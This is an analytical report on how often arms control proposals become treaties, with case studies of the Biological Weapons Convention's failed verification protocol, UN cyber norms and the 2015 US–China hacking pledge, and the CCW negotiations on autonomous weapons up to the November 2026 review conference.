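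States adopted the convention and all three major powers eventually joined, but its effect on their behaviour is harder to assess. One superpower had disarmed before it was bound, and the other expanded its arsenal. Scharre and Lamberth nevertheless count the ban among the most successful agreements, despite the violations. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) likewise gives it much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming as widespread as many commentators had feared. These assessments are plausible if success means that few states have biological weapons, but without verification, the number that do is partly a guess.

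### The protocol that failed in 2001

The parties tried to repair the treaty in small steps. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information about relevant research, and in 1991 they asked government experts to study possible verification measures. In 1995 a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, began work on a binding protocol. Over six and a half years and 23 sessions it produced a 343-page draft full of disputed passages. The group's chairman, Tibor Tóth, then cut the draft to a 218-page compromise.

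The compromise would have required certain laboratories and factories to make declarations, and would have allowed visits to some of them and investigations of suspected violations. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, by Pearson, Dando and Sims, records that on 23 and 24 July 2001 speakers representing over 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks supported it as the basis for a final decision. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the United States would not accept the text even with changes.

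The main argument of International Information Programs' *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) was that inspection methods designed for chemical weapons do not work in biology. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of factories with recognisable equipment. Governments can list those factories, inspectors can visit them regularly, and an unlisted one would be suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Inspectors would see a nearly random sample, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating.

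Mahley also said that visits would put trade secrets and American research on biological defence at risk. The same inspections can be too intrusive for honest laboratories and still too weak to catch a cheat, because a company that declares its plant has to let visitors in, but a government can leave a secret laboratory off the list.

Supporters of the protocol hoped that declarations, visits and investigations together would make a government doubt that it could keep a programme secret, though they never expected inspectors to find every hidden laboratory. Former US ambassador Leonard told Congress that completing the protocol would improve US security despite its flaws, according to a summary published with Mahley's (2001) testimony in *The Biological Weapons Convention*. The Soviet case supports both sides. Regular visits to Biopreparat's supposedly civilian sites would have made the deception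 harder to maintain, but Russia later kept its military laboratories closed despite signing a promise to open them.

The American rejection ended the negotiation, but the text needed general agreement and might have failed anyway over export controls. Mahley quoted another delegation's demand that groups of countries coordinating their export controls dissolve once the protocol took effect, and the United States opposed this demand.

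### A second attempt since 2022

Verification then stayed off the formal agenda for 21 years. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. The group decides by consensus and must report to a review conference in 2027.

In August 2026 the group finished its penultimate session with five working days left out of about 60. UN staff calculated that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report's text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure is a poor guide to the chance of success, because agreement on individual passages lapses if the states do not accept the whole report, and the remaining passages include the hardest ones. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and the United States had questioned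 the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that states also disagreed about how freely countries should share biological materials and technology.

Even if the talks fully succeeded, they would not introduce inspections. The report would recommend two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to promote peaceful cooperation. It would mainly settle what later discussions on verification should cover. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without agreement the process could collapse and put states back where they were in 2021. The last session opened on 7 December 2026 with a video message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who noted that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance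 (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

### The slower chemical treaty

When states separated the negotiations on biological and chemical weapons in 1971, they promised in Article IX of the BWC to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention took another two decades, but it created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the organisation can send inspectors to any member state, for routine visits or to investigate alleged violations, and it verifies that members destroy their declared stocks and production plants.

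| Clock starts | Clock stops | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal or draft, 1968 | Adoption | 3 years | 24 years |
| Adoption | Entry into force | 3 years | Under 5 years |
| First proposal or draft, 1968 | Ban with inspections in force | Not after 58 years | 29 years |

Governments adopted a ban on biological weapons sooner than one on chemical weapons, but they reached a verifiable ban sooner for chemical weapons. The British plan to ban the easier weapon first worked. Agreeing on the easier obligations first and adding inspections later has not worked, probably in part because a government that dislikes inspections can keep the existing ban and refuse anything further.

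Comparing the two treaties does not establish that inspections delayed the chemical one by about twenty years, because the treaties also differed in other ways. Many armies valued their chemical weapons as a deterrent, whereas the United States had already given up its biological ones, and the chemical talks ended only after the Cold War had. Inspections may even have made the chemical treaty possible. The United States argued in 1969 that states would not give up chemical weapons without assurance about their rivals, so a treaty without inspections might have come no sooner, or not at all.

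The two cases also do not prove that inspectors would have stopped the Soviet programme. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the chemical convention, despite inspections, and failed to cooperate with the inspectors. But the convention gave the other members a way to investigate, and they suspended some of Syria's rights. In the Soviet case, Britain and the United States had to rely on defectors and private appeals to a government that denied everything.

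## Cyber operations: voluntary norms and no arms control treaty

States have not agreed on even a ban without inspections for cyber operations, in which a government breaks into other people's computers to spy, interrupt services or destroy equipment. UN diplomats have discussed the subject since 1998 and have produced eleven voluntary norms and a permanent forum for further talks, but no treaty restricting what states may build or use. The United States and China reached an agreement more quickly in 2015, when they promised not to engage in commercial espionage by hacking. Recorded Chinese intrusions fell by about 90%, but most of the fall came before the promise.

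### From a Russian resolution to a permanent forum

Russia put information security on the UN's agenda in 1998 with a General Assembly resolution that asked governments for their views on it. Six Groups of Governmental Experts have worked on it since 2004, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. These were small bodies that could report only by consensus, and four of the six did so, in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021.

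The 2013 group agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do with computers. The 2015 group wrote the eleven norms. The next group tried to settle how the law applies but broke up in June 2017 without a report. The United States wanted explicit text on self-defence, countermeasures and the laws of war, and Cuba and others refused because they thought such text would legitimise fighting in cyberspace. Cuba's position has hardly changed since. In its statement in the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), it warns against "tacitly consenting to the possibility of armed conflict in cyberspace".

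In 2018 the General Assembly split the talks in two. Russia and its co-sponsors got an open-ended working group, which any UN member could join, and the United States and its allies got a sixth expert group. Both reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the 2015 norms. A second working group held eleven sessions and adopted its final report on 11 July 2025. Six of the eight bodies therefore succeeded by their own standard, a high rate for a consensus process. But much of what they agreed on repeated earlier agreements. Grigsby had already complained in *The 2015 GGE Report* of language recycled from earlier texts.

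The most practical result is a directory of officials whom governments can contact during a serious incident. The experts recommended the directory in 2015, and the UN launched it on 9 May 2024. According to the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), the secretariat tests the directory with a message every six months.

That report also set up the permanent forum, called the Global Mechanism. It decides by consensus, and its first meeting, in March 2026, ended without agreement on an agenda. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* records that Iran and Russia wanted changes to bring the agenda into line with the mandate. The first full session adopted an agenda without objection on 20 July. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR),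 lists two working groups. Australia and Egypt lead the one on threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the one on helping states build up their defences. Nicaragua, Venezuela and others argued that states should have chosen these leaders themselves.

Delegates made 324 statements in five days and took no decision on new norms or law. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, promised to preserve consensus but asked delegations not to turn it into "an endless negotiation over every word". Global Partners Digital (2026), a civil society group, had warned in April that progress would slow if states treated consensus as unanimity. The working groups' first meetings were scheduled for 7–11 December 2026.

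### What states agreed to in 2015

The norms are in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Experts from 20 states accepted them, including the United States, Russia and China. Three of the norms describe things a state should not do:

- damage another country's critical infrastructure, or support others who do;
- knowingly let people use its territory for internationally wrongful acts;
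- attack another state's computer emergency response teams, or use its own teams to attack.

The other eight norms cover cooperation and good practice. States should work together on security, weigh all the evidence before blaming anyone for an incident, help prosecute criminals and terrorists, and respect human rights online. They should also protect their own infrastructure, answer requests for help, keep supply chains secure and report software vulnerabilities.

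The infrastructure norm is the most important, but it covers only a state's activity that is "contrary to its obligations under international law". A government that considers an operation lawful, such as a wartime attack on an enemy's military communications, can therefore say the norm does not apply. Governments also decide for themselves which of their infrastructure is critical.

The territory norm covers only what a state "knowingly" allows, so a government can plead ignorance about hackers in its country, at least until a victim complains. South Africa told the Global Mechanism in July 2026 that a state must act once it receives notice. The norm on emergency response teams is much narrower. These teams repair the damage after an attack, so protecting them resembles protecting medics in war. Governments can also say exactly which teams they have authorised.

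No norm limits the development or possession of cyber weapons. The experts observed that a number of states were developing military capabilities but did not ask them to stop. The closest they came was recommending that states seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools. They also wrote that norms do not prohibit anything international law otherwise allows.

### Why there is no treaty

Russia and China want new law. They and four Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct, which the 2015 experts noted but did not adopt. In 2023 Russia and several partners submitted the outline of a full convention. In 2025 Russia's delegation called the automatic application of existing law to cyberspace unacceptable. Eleven states, including Russia and China, complained in a joint statement that the working group had given too little attention to binding obligations. Russia pressed for binding agreements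 again in July 2026, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by NAMIB, a Russian association.

The United States and its allies reply that the law already exists and that governments should follow it. Digital Watch reports that at the July 2025 talks France asked to delete passages that emphasised new norms, and the United States supported the request. A year later the EU's delegate called existing law "fit for purpose", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, answered Cuba's old objection by saying that applying the laws of war to cyber operations does not make conflict more likely, while failing to apply them leaves civilians less protected. Western governments have also suspected that a treaty on "information security" would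 help governments censor the internet.

Pacific island states took a position between the two camps. They cautioned against moving to binding rules before smaller countries have the lawyers to judge whether existing law has gaps. The 2025 report left the question open by providing for further discussion of binding obligations "if appropriate".

Even without this dispute, a limit on cyber weapons would be hard to check. Satellites can count missile silos, but a program fits on any computer and is easy to copy. Security firms use many of the same tools to test their clients' networks. When states complained in 2025 about the growing market in commercial hacking tools, they still insisted that such tools had lawful uses. A government also could not show its weapons to an inspector without revealing the software flaws they exploit, which its rivals could then repair. States rarely control technologies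 that are so widely used and whose military and civilian versions are so hard to tell apart.

This better explains why states have not limited possession than why they have not banned certain uses. States banned the use of blinding lasers without providing for inspections. A similar ban on cyberattacks against hospitals or power grids would need only a way to establish afterwards who was responsible. That is difficult, as the 2015 experts noted, but governments do publicly accuse one another of particular attacks. The legal dispute was probably the bigger obstacle to such a ban.

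### A treaty on crime

The UN adopted a binding treaty, the Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024 and opened it for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It requires its parties to criminalise acts such as illegal access to computers, and to help one another collect electronic evidence. It enters into force after 40 ratifications. It is not an arms control treaty, because it does not restrict what armies and intelligence services may build or do.

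Russia, which proposed the UN cybercrime convention, cites it as proof that existing law was insufficient. The argument is weak for states' own weapons, because governments gave up very little by agreeing to prosecute criminals. The negotiation took five years, counting from the General Assembly's decision in December 2019 to start it. Its rules allowed decisions on substance by a two-thirds vote, which the rules for talks on state behaviour have never allowed.

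### The US–China promise of 2015

On 25 September 2015, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, he and Barack Obama announced an understanding that their officials had worked out in a few weeks. They pledged that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", as quoted in SC Media's *China cyber incursions drop, but more focused, report*. The pledge covered theft meant to give companies a commercial advantage, but not spying on governments and armed forces, and it included no inspections or penalties.

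The best public evidence on what followed comes from FireEye, an American security company that tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It documented more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). That June, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

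But the decline started too early for the promise to explain all of it. FireEye's *Red Line Drawn* dates it to mid-2014, more than a year before the summit. The steepest fall came in the summer of 2015, while the two governments were preparing for the visit and Washington was considering sanctions. There was not much left to reduce by the time the leaders spoke. Lawfare, reading FireEye's chart, puts the monthly figure at 60 to 70 in 2014 and below ten from the autumn of 2015.

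American pressure is one plausible cause. Kevin Mandia, who had just become FireEye's chief executive, credited the embarrassment caused by a 2013 report in which his earlier company exposed a Chinese military hacking unit, and the 2014 US indictment of five of the unit's officers (interview in NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*). Another is Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, which brought scattered hacking operations under central control. Both fit the timing, and FireEye thought both had contributed. The promise may still have had some effect before it was made, since China had reason to cut back ahead of a summit where hacking would be a main subject.

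The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye's figures covered only what it could see, mostly on its clients' networks, and it described the remaining threat as smaller but more focused. But MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that intelligence officials quietly agreed that activity had fallen, so better concealment probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

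Compliance is harder to judge than volume. CIO's *FireEye* reports that 13 of the 72 groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between the promise and June 2016. The victims included semiconductor and aerospace companies. Some of these intrusions may have been military espionage, which the promise allowed. An outsider who sees only the break-in cannot tell who will use the stolen files.

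Any restraint did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said publicly that China was violating the understanding. The next month the Justice Department charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with hacking companies in a campaign that continued into 2018. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less to gain from keeping the promise.

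### Have the UN norms changed behaviour?

Some evidence suggests that governments take the norms seriously. The contact directory now exists, and Russia, which proposed it, still praises it. The EU's delegate told a July 2026 session that more than 100 states had published their views on how international law applies, individually or through a regional body. Governments also have an agreed standard to cite when they accuse another state. At the same session, Ukraine defended public accusations and sanctions as a joint protest against malicious behaviour. These are the main way of enforcing the norms, which carry no penalties of their own.

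The evidence on attacks is much less encouraging. In December 2015, less than six months after the experts finished their report, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and others, including the 2017 NotPetya malware, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Russia denies responsibility. In 2015 the experts wrote that cyber operations were becoming more likely in future conflicts. Ten years later the working group wrote that states had already used them in several regions, and that malicious incidents by states and others were still increasing.

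Attacks might have risen even more without the norms, since far more equipment is now connected to the internet. But this is hard to test, because no comparable group of states went without the norms, and attacks that governments decided against leave no public record. The norms have probably made it easier to condemn an attack, but there is little sign that they have prevented many.

### Scoring the case

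| | Text agreed | Major powers | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty limiting cyber weapons | No, after 28 years | None | No treaty to test |
| UN norms | Yes, in 2015, without legal force | All three | Little evidence of it |
| US–China promise | Yes, in a few weeks, without legal force | United States and China | Possibly, for two or three years |

If only treaties count, cyber operations are one long failure. Counting non-binding commitments adds two cases in which states agreed on a text, but neither commitment clearly changed behaviour. The quick bilateral promise is more likely to have done so, perhaps because the United States had already brought charges and could threaten sanctions.

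Counting from 1998, Laplace's rule gives a 5/34 chance, or about 15%, of a treaty on state cyber operations in the next five years. That is probably too high, because the forum responsible decides by consensus and the United States and the EU still see no need for new law.

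## Autonomous weapons: talks since 2013 without a treaty

Since 2013, states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action after activation. About a hundred governments want a treaty, but Russia and the United States say that existing law is enough. The two disagree on cyber operations, where Russia wants a treaty and the United States says that existing law is enough. On 21 November 2026, the CCW states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028, but they left open whether it would be legally binding.

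### From informal meetings to a draft text

In November 2013 the CCW's parties asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 a review conference replaced them with a formal Group of Governmental Experts open to every party. The group first met in November 2017.

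The group's first result was a set of eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. Every military power could accept them because none had to give up anything. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law (the laws of war) applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for using them and cannot transfer accountability to a machine. Under the principles, states should also review new weapons for legality and consider the risk that terrorists might acquire them. The list also protects peaceful uses of the technology and names the CCW as an appropriate forum.

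Later mandates moved the group slowly towards a text. In December 2021 states told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (CCW, 2022), and in 2023 they asked for elements of an instrument. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, began drafting these in 2024 as a "rolling text" that he revised from session to session.

In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that monitors the talks, support for negotiating from the text grew from just over 40 states to over 70 during the week of the March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined.

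The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN (2026) transcript. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold calls the adopted report heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold writes a newsletter for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but a weak text was always likely because the experts' mandate required consensus.

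### The General Assembly votes and the 2026 deadline

Supporters of a treaty have also gone to the UN General Assembly, where Russia and the United States have no veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, votes on a resolution first, and the full Assembly votes a few weeks later.

| | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly, in favour |
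|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164 |

The full Assembly's figures for 2023 and 2024 are from *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, and the 2025 figure is from the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The First Committee approved a fourth resolution on 29 October 2026 with 163 votes in favour, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

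The 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it in committee, and China and Israel were among the eight states that abstained, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The next resolution arranged talks in New York that, for the first time, included all states, according to *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) by Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of campaign groups. The alliance reported in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) that the third resolution called on the CCW to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiations".

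These majorities overstate support for a treaty, because a government can vote for more discussion without wanting binding rules, as the United States did in 2023.

In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC urged states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* notes that delegates were still repeating this call two years later. But neither Guterres nor the ICRC president can set a deadline for the CCW. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Robert in den Bosch, who chairs the talks, said in March 2026 that states would realistically miss it.

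### What the dispute is about

The definition determines which weapons any rule would cover. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This would cover a drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks any it finds, but probably not one that flies the last stretch on its own towards a tank its pilot has selected. Some states object to the word "lethal", since a weapon that only wounds people or destroys vehicles raises many of the same problems. The group accepted the wording provisionally, on the understanding that no part was final until it had agreed on everything.

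States also disagree about how involved humans must be. Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", which usually means that a person understands what the weapon will attack, limits where and for how long it operates, and can stop it. The United States prefers "human judgment", which a commander can exercise before launch by deciding that a weapon suits the mission. The draft combined the two as "context appropriate human judgment and control". Both sides can claim success with this phrase, but it does not settle whether anyone has to watch the weapon after launch.

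Most supporters of a treaty want two tiers of rules that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The hard question is which weapons to ban. If the ban covers only weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, it adds little, because using them is already illegal. Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed also banning weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict and weapons designed to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the targets, area and duration of an attack. Military powers resist these additions, which would forbid things that are arguably legal now.

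The last question is whether an agreement should be legally binding. In 2022, according to Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament programme, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States proposed "principles and good practices", while Argentina, Costa Rica, Nigeria, the Philippines and others called for a binding instrument. The phrase "without prejudging its nature" in the 2023 mandate let both groups work on the same draft. SIPRI (2025) found some common ground on policy but thought that results would take more political will and leadership. The drafting in 2026 supports this judgement, since the experts could agree on language about human control as long as they left open whether it would be legally binding.

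### Who wants what, and why

The United States argues that the laws of war already govern every weapon, and that autonomous weapons may follow them better than people do. If a system could tell a tank from a bus more reliably than a frightened soldier can, it would spare civilians, and a ban written too early could rule it out. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The United States has recently become more hostile to UN action on military AI in general. In November 2025 it joined Russia in opposing two broader resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

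Russia, too, says that existing law needs no adaptation and that autonomous systems can outperform human operators, and it argues that states should not regulate weapons they have yet to define. The war in Ukraine gives it a more immediate reason to resist new rules, because jamming cuts the link between pilots and their drones, and a drone that can finish an attack without the link is much more useful to an army. Russia's position suggests that its enthusiasm for new law on cyber operations does not reflect a general preference for treaties.

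China has said since 2018 that it favours banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2022 paper it distinguished "unacceptable" systems from "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable system, among other things, runs without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations, and hardly any army would want such a weapon. China has a fair argument that a broad definition would cover defensive systems that many countries already rely on, but a ban based on its own definition would permit nearly all current development, including China's.

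India mainly argues that the talks should stay in the CCW, which includes the leading military powers and weighs their defence needs against humanitarian concerns, so its rules would apply to the states that matter most. In India's view, a parallel process could produce a treaty that restrains only countries without the weapons. The experience with cluster munitions partly supports this argument. India also borders two nuclear-armed rivals and does not want to accept limits before it knows what the technology can do.

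Israel likewise prefers to apply existing law case by case. It argues that autonomy can improve accuracy and reduce harm to civilians, and that nobody can yet say which uses will prove unacceptable. It also has more to lose from a treaty than most countries, because an Israeli company has for decades sold the Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them.

Supporters of a treaty include Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan. They argue that a machine cannot be held responsible for an unlawful killing and that its commander may be able to blame the software. Many also consider it degrading to let an algorithm decide that a person should die. They also argue that these weapons will be cheap and easy to copy, so a race between large powers will end with armed groups owning them too. Pakistan fears falling further behind India. Many of the others could not afford to compete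 in such a race, so they would give up little by signing a treaty.

Some states with strong militaries have moved towards this group. France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan were among the governments behind Brazil's statement, which said they were ready to negotiate "an instrument" (working paper by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, 2025). That is a weaker commitment than supporting a binding ban.

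### Weapons already in use

Whether autonomous weapons are already in use depends on the definition. Warships have carried guns that automatically detect and shoot down incoming missiles since around 1980, and few people object to them. Israel's Harpy drone attacks radars without a human choosing each one. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, but did not establish whether the drones had chosen human targets on their own.

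The evidence from current wars is also hard to interpret. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, describes growing deployment of these weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere. But people fly most military drones by remote control, so the number of drones is a poor measure of autonomy. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) states that autonomous weapons "are already a reality" and are spreading fast. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in select instances but not on a wide scale. The activists' account is probably closer to the truth for weapons that target people or vehicles rather than missiles or radars.

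Even limited use of autonomous weapons makes a ban harder to reach than it was when the talks began. Armies at war are learning how useful autonomy is, and each successful use gives governments another reason to refuse a ban. Deployment could also help the campaign for a ban if it produced many visible victims, as unexploded bombs in Lebanon helped the campaign against cluster munitions. So far, few casualties can be clearly attributed to a machine's decision.

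### The Seventh Review Conference

The expert group's mandate expired in 2026, so the review conference of 16–21 November had to decide what came next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a new protocol. Their timetable was 25 days of talks over three sessions in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The seven states named no specific prohibitions and proposed to build on the elements agreed in September. On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

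Delegates spent the start of the week on procedure because Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, including the European Union. Russia had used the same method before. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia would confirm the rules of the November 2024 meeting only if observers accepted restrictions, so delegates met informally. In 2025 the parties avoided a repeat by holding an annual meeting that lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will.

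In the debate, a clear majority backed Schialer's plan, and a dozen states wanted the faster one-year deadline. Guterres urged delegates by video to move towards binding rules with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But under the consensus rule, the majority had to bargain with the states that opposed it.

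| When | What the draft said |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
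| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

The arguments over content went the same way. By Thursday the draft described the protocol's main purpose as clarifying or codifying existing law, with new rules only "where necessary", which was close to what the United States and Russia had wanted all along. The "framework protocol" that followed confused delegates because the CCW is already a framework to which states attach protocols.

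Russia made the final refusal, objecting to the word "negotiate" even after the majority had dropped its demand for a binding result. The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, but delegates suspected that the lack of instructions was a tactic.

The United States opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to the Swissinfo report quoted by Ziegler, and Løvold describes it weakening the text alongside Russia for most of the week. But the last changes addressed Russian objections, so it is unclear whether the United States would have blocked the 2:00 version by itself, and a change in the American position alone would not have saved the original proposal.

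### Half full or half empty

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the mandate to begin drafting an instrument a major step forward. Organisers have reason to praise their own conference, but the successive mandates partly support their view. States asked for "possible measures" in 2021, for "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and for an instrument in 2026.

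Campaigners saw the decision as two more years of delay. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, said states had agreed only to keep talking, for the 14th year, while the weapons enabled atrocities. Løvold objected that the decision left the instrument's legal status open, so Russia or the United States could still veto a binding protocol at a later meeting.

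The campaigners have the better case on the prospects for a treaty. The 2021 mandate already used the word "elaborate", and five years of work under that and later mandates did not settle whether an instrument would be legally binding. The new deadline is only for drafting an instrument, and states could meet it with a list of voluntary practices. Nakamitsu's reading is stronger if a non-binding text counts as success, because the parties have now committed to producing some kind of document.

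### Ways around the consensus rule

One route is to negotiate a new protocol within the CCW. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties, currently 65 of 128, can have a conference called to consider one. In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties among the states ready to negotiate on the draft text, which on paper is enough to call the conference. Adopting a protocol there would be harder, because the convention requires protocols to be adopted in the same manner as the convention itself, which states agreed by consensus in 1980.

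The General Assembly could avoid the veto by voting to open negotiations under rules that allow majority decisions, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Austria has led the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons, and campaigners have long regarded the Assembly as an alternative to the CCW. Negotiations there would include countries that are not parties to the CCW and give small states an equal vote. Russia and India have insisted that the subject belongs in the CCW, which meets in Geneva.

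Willing governments could also negotiate a treaty by themselves, as Norway and its partners did on cluster munitions. According to Le Poidevin of Reuters, In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue such a treaty if the review conference failed. After the conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about legal rules would have to seek them outside the CCW.

It is uncertain how many would follow. The governments that joined Brazil's statement said they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW", and some of them, such as France and Germany, may see little point in rules that leave out Russia and the United States. The security situation in Europe has also changed since the Oslo Process. Several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia, and they are unlikely to give up autonomous weapons while Russia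 keeps its own.

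## How often proposals become treaties and how long it takes

A base rate requires counts across many negotiations. There are good counts of concluded agreements, but counts of all attempts, including failures, are much harder to find, and the available ones cover few cases.

### How many agreements there are

States have made about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, according to Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, a book on when adversaries turn to arms control. That is about seven a decade, and the total is only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

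Vaynman uses Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's broad 1961 definition of arms control. It covers any military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Demilitarised zones count, as do terms that a winner imposes on a loser, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles. The agreement has to be in writing, which excludes tacit restraint.

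The comparison with war shows how rare these agreements are, but it isn't a success rate, because most of the many pairs of rivals that could have negotiated a limit on some weapon in a given year never tried. The total of 225 also doesn't show how many agreements dealt with a technology that was new at the time.

Researchers at Uppsala University released a second database in June 2024 and extended it a year later (Alva Myrdal Centre, *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*). It covers agreements since 1817 and held 128 when *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) analysed it. Vaynman's count of 225 is higher partly because it starts earlier and probably also because the two databases have different rules about what to include.

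Agreements in the Uppsala data are spread unevenly over time. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The average is about six a decade, which is not close to the count for any of the three. Relations between the major powers suggest that the late 2020s will be more like the 2000s than the 1990s, so a forecast based on the long-run average would probably be too high.

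### How many attempts succeed

A success rate also has to include the proposals that failed. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* set out to list every arms control agreement proposed since 1945, with the dates of signature and entry into force for those that got that far. Starting from proposals instead of treaties is the right design, but the published description of the data set gives no totals by stage. We therefore can't calculate a success rate from it and have to use smaller tallies.

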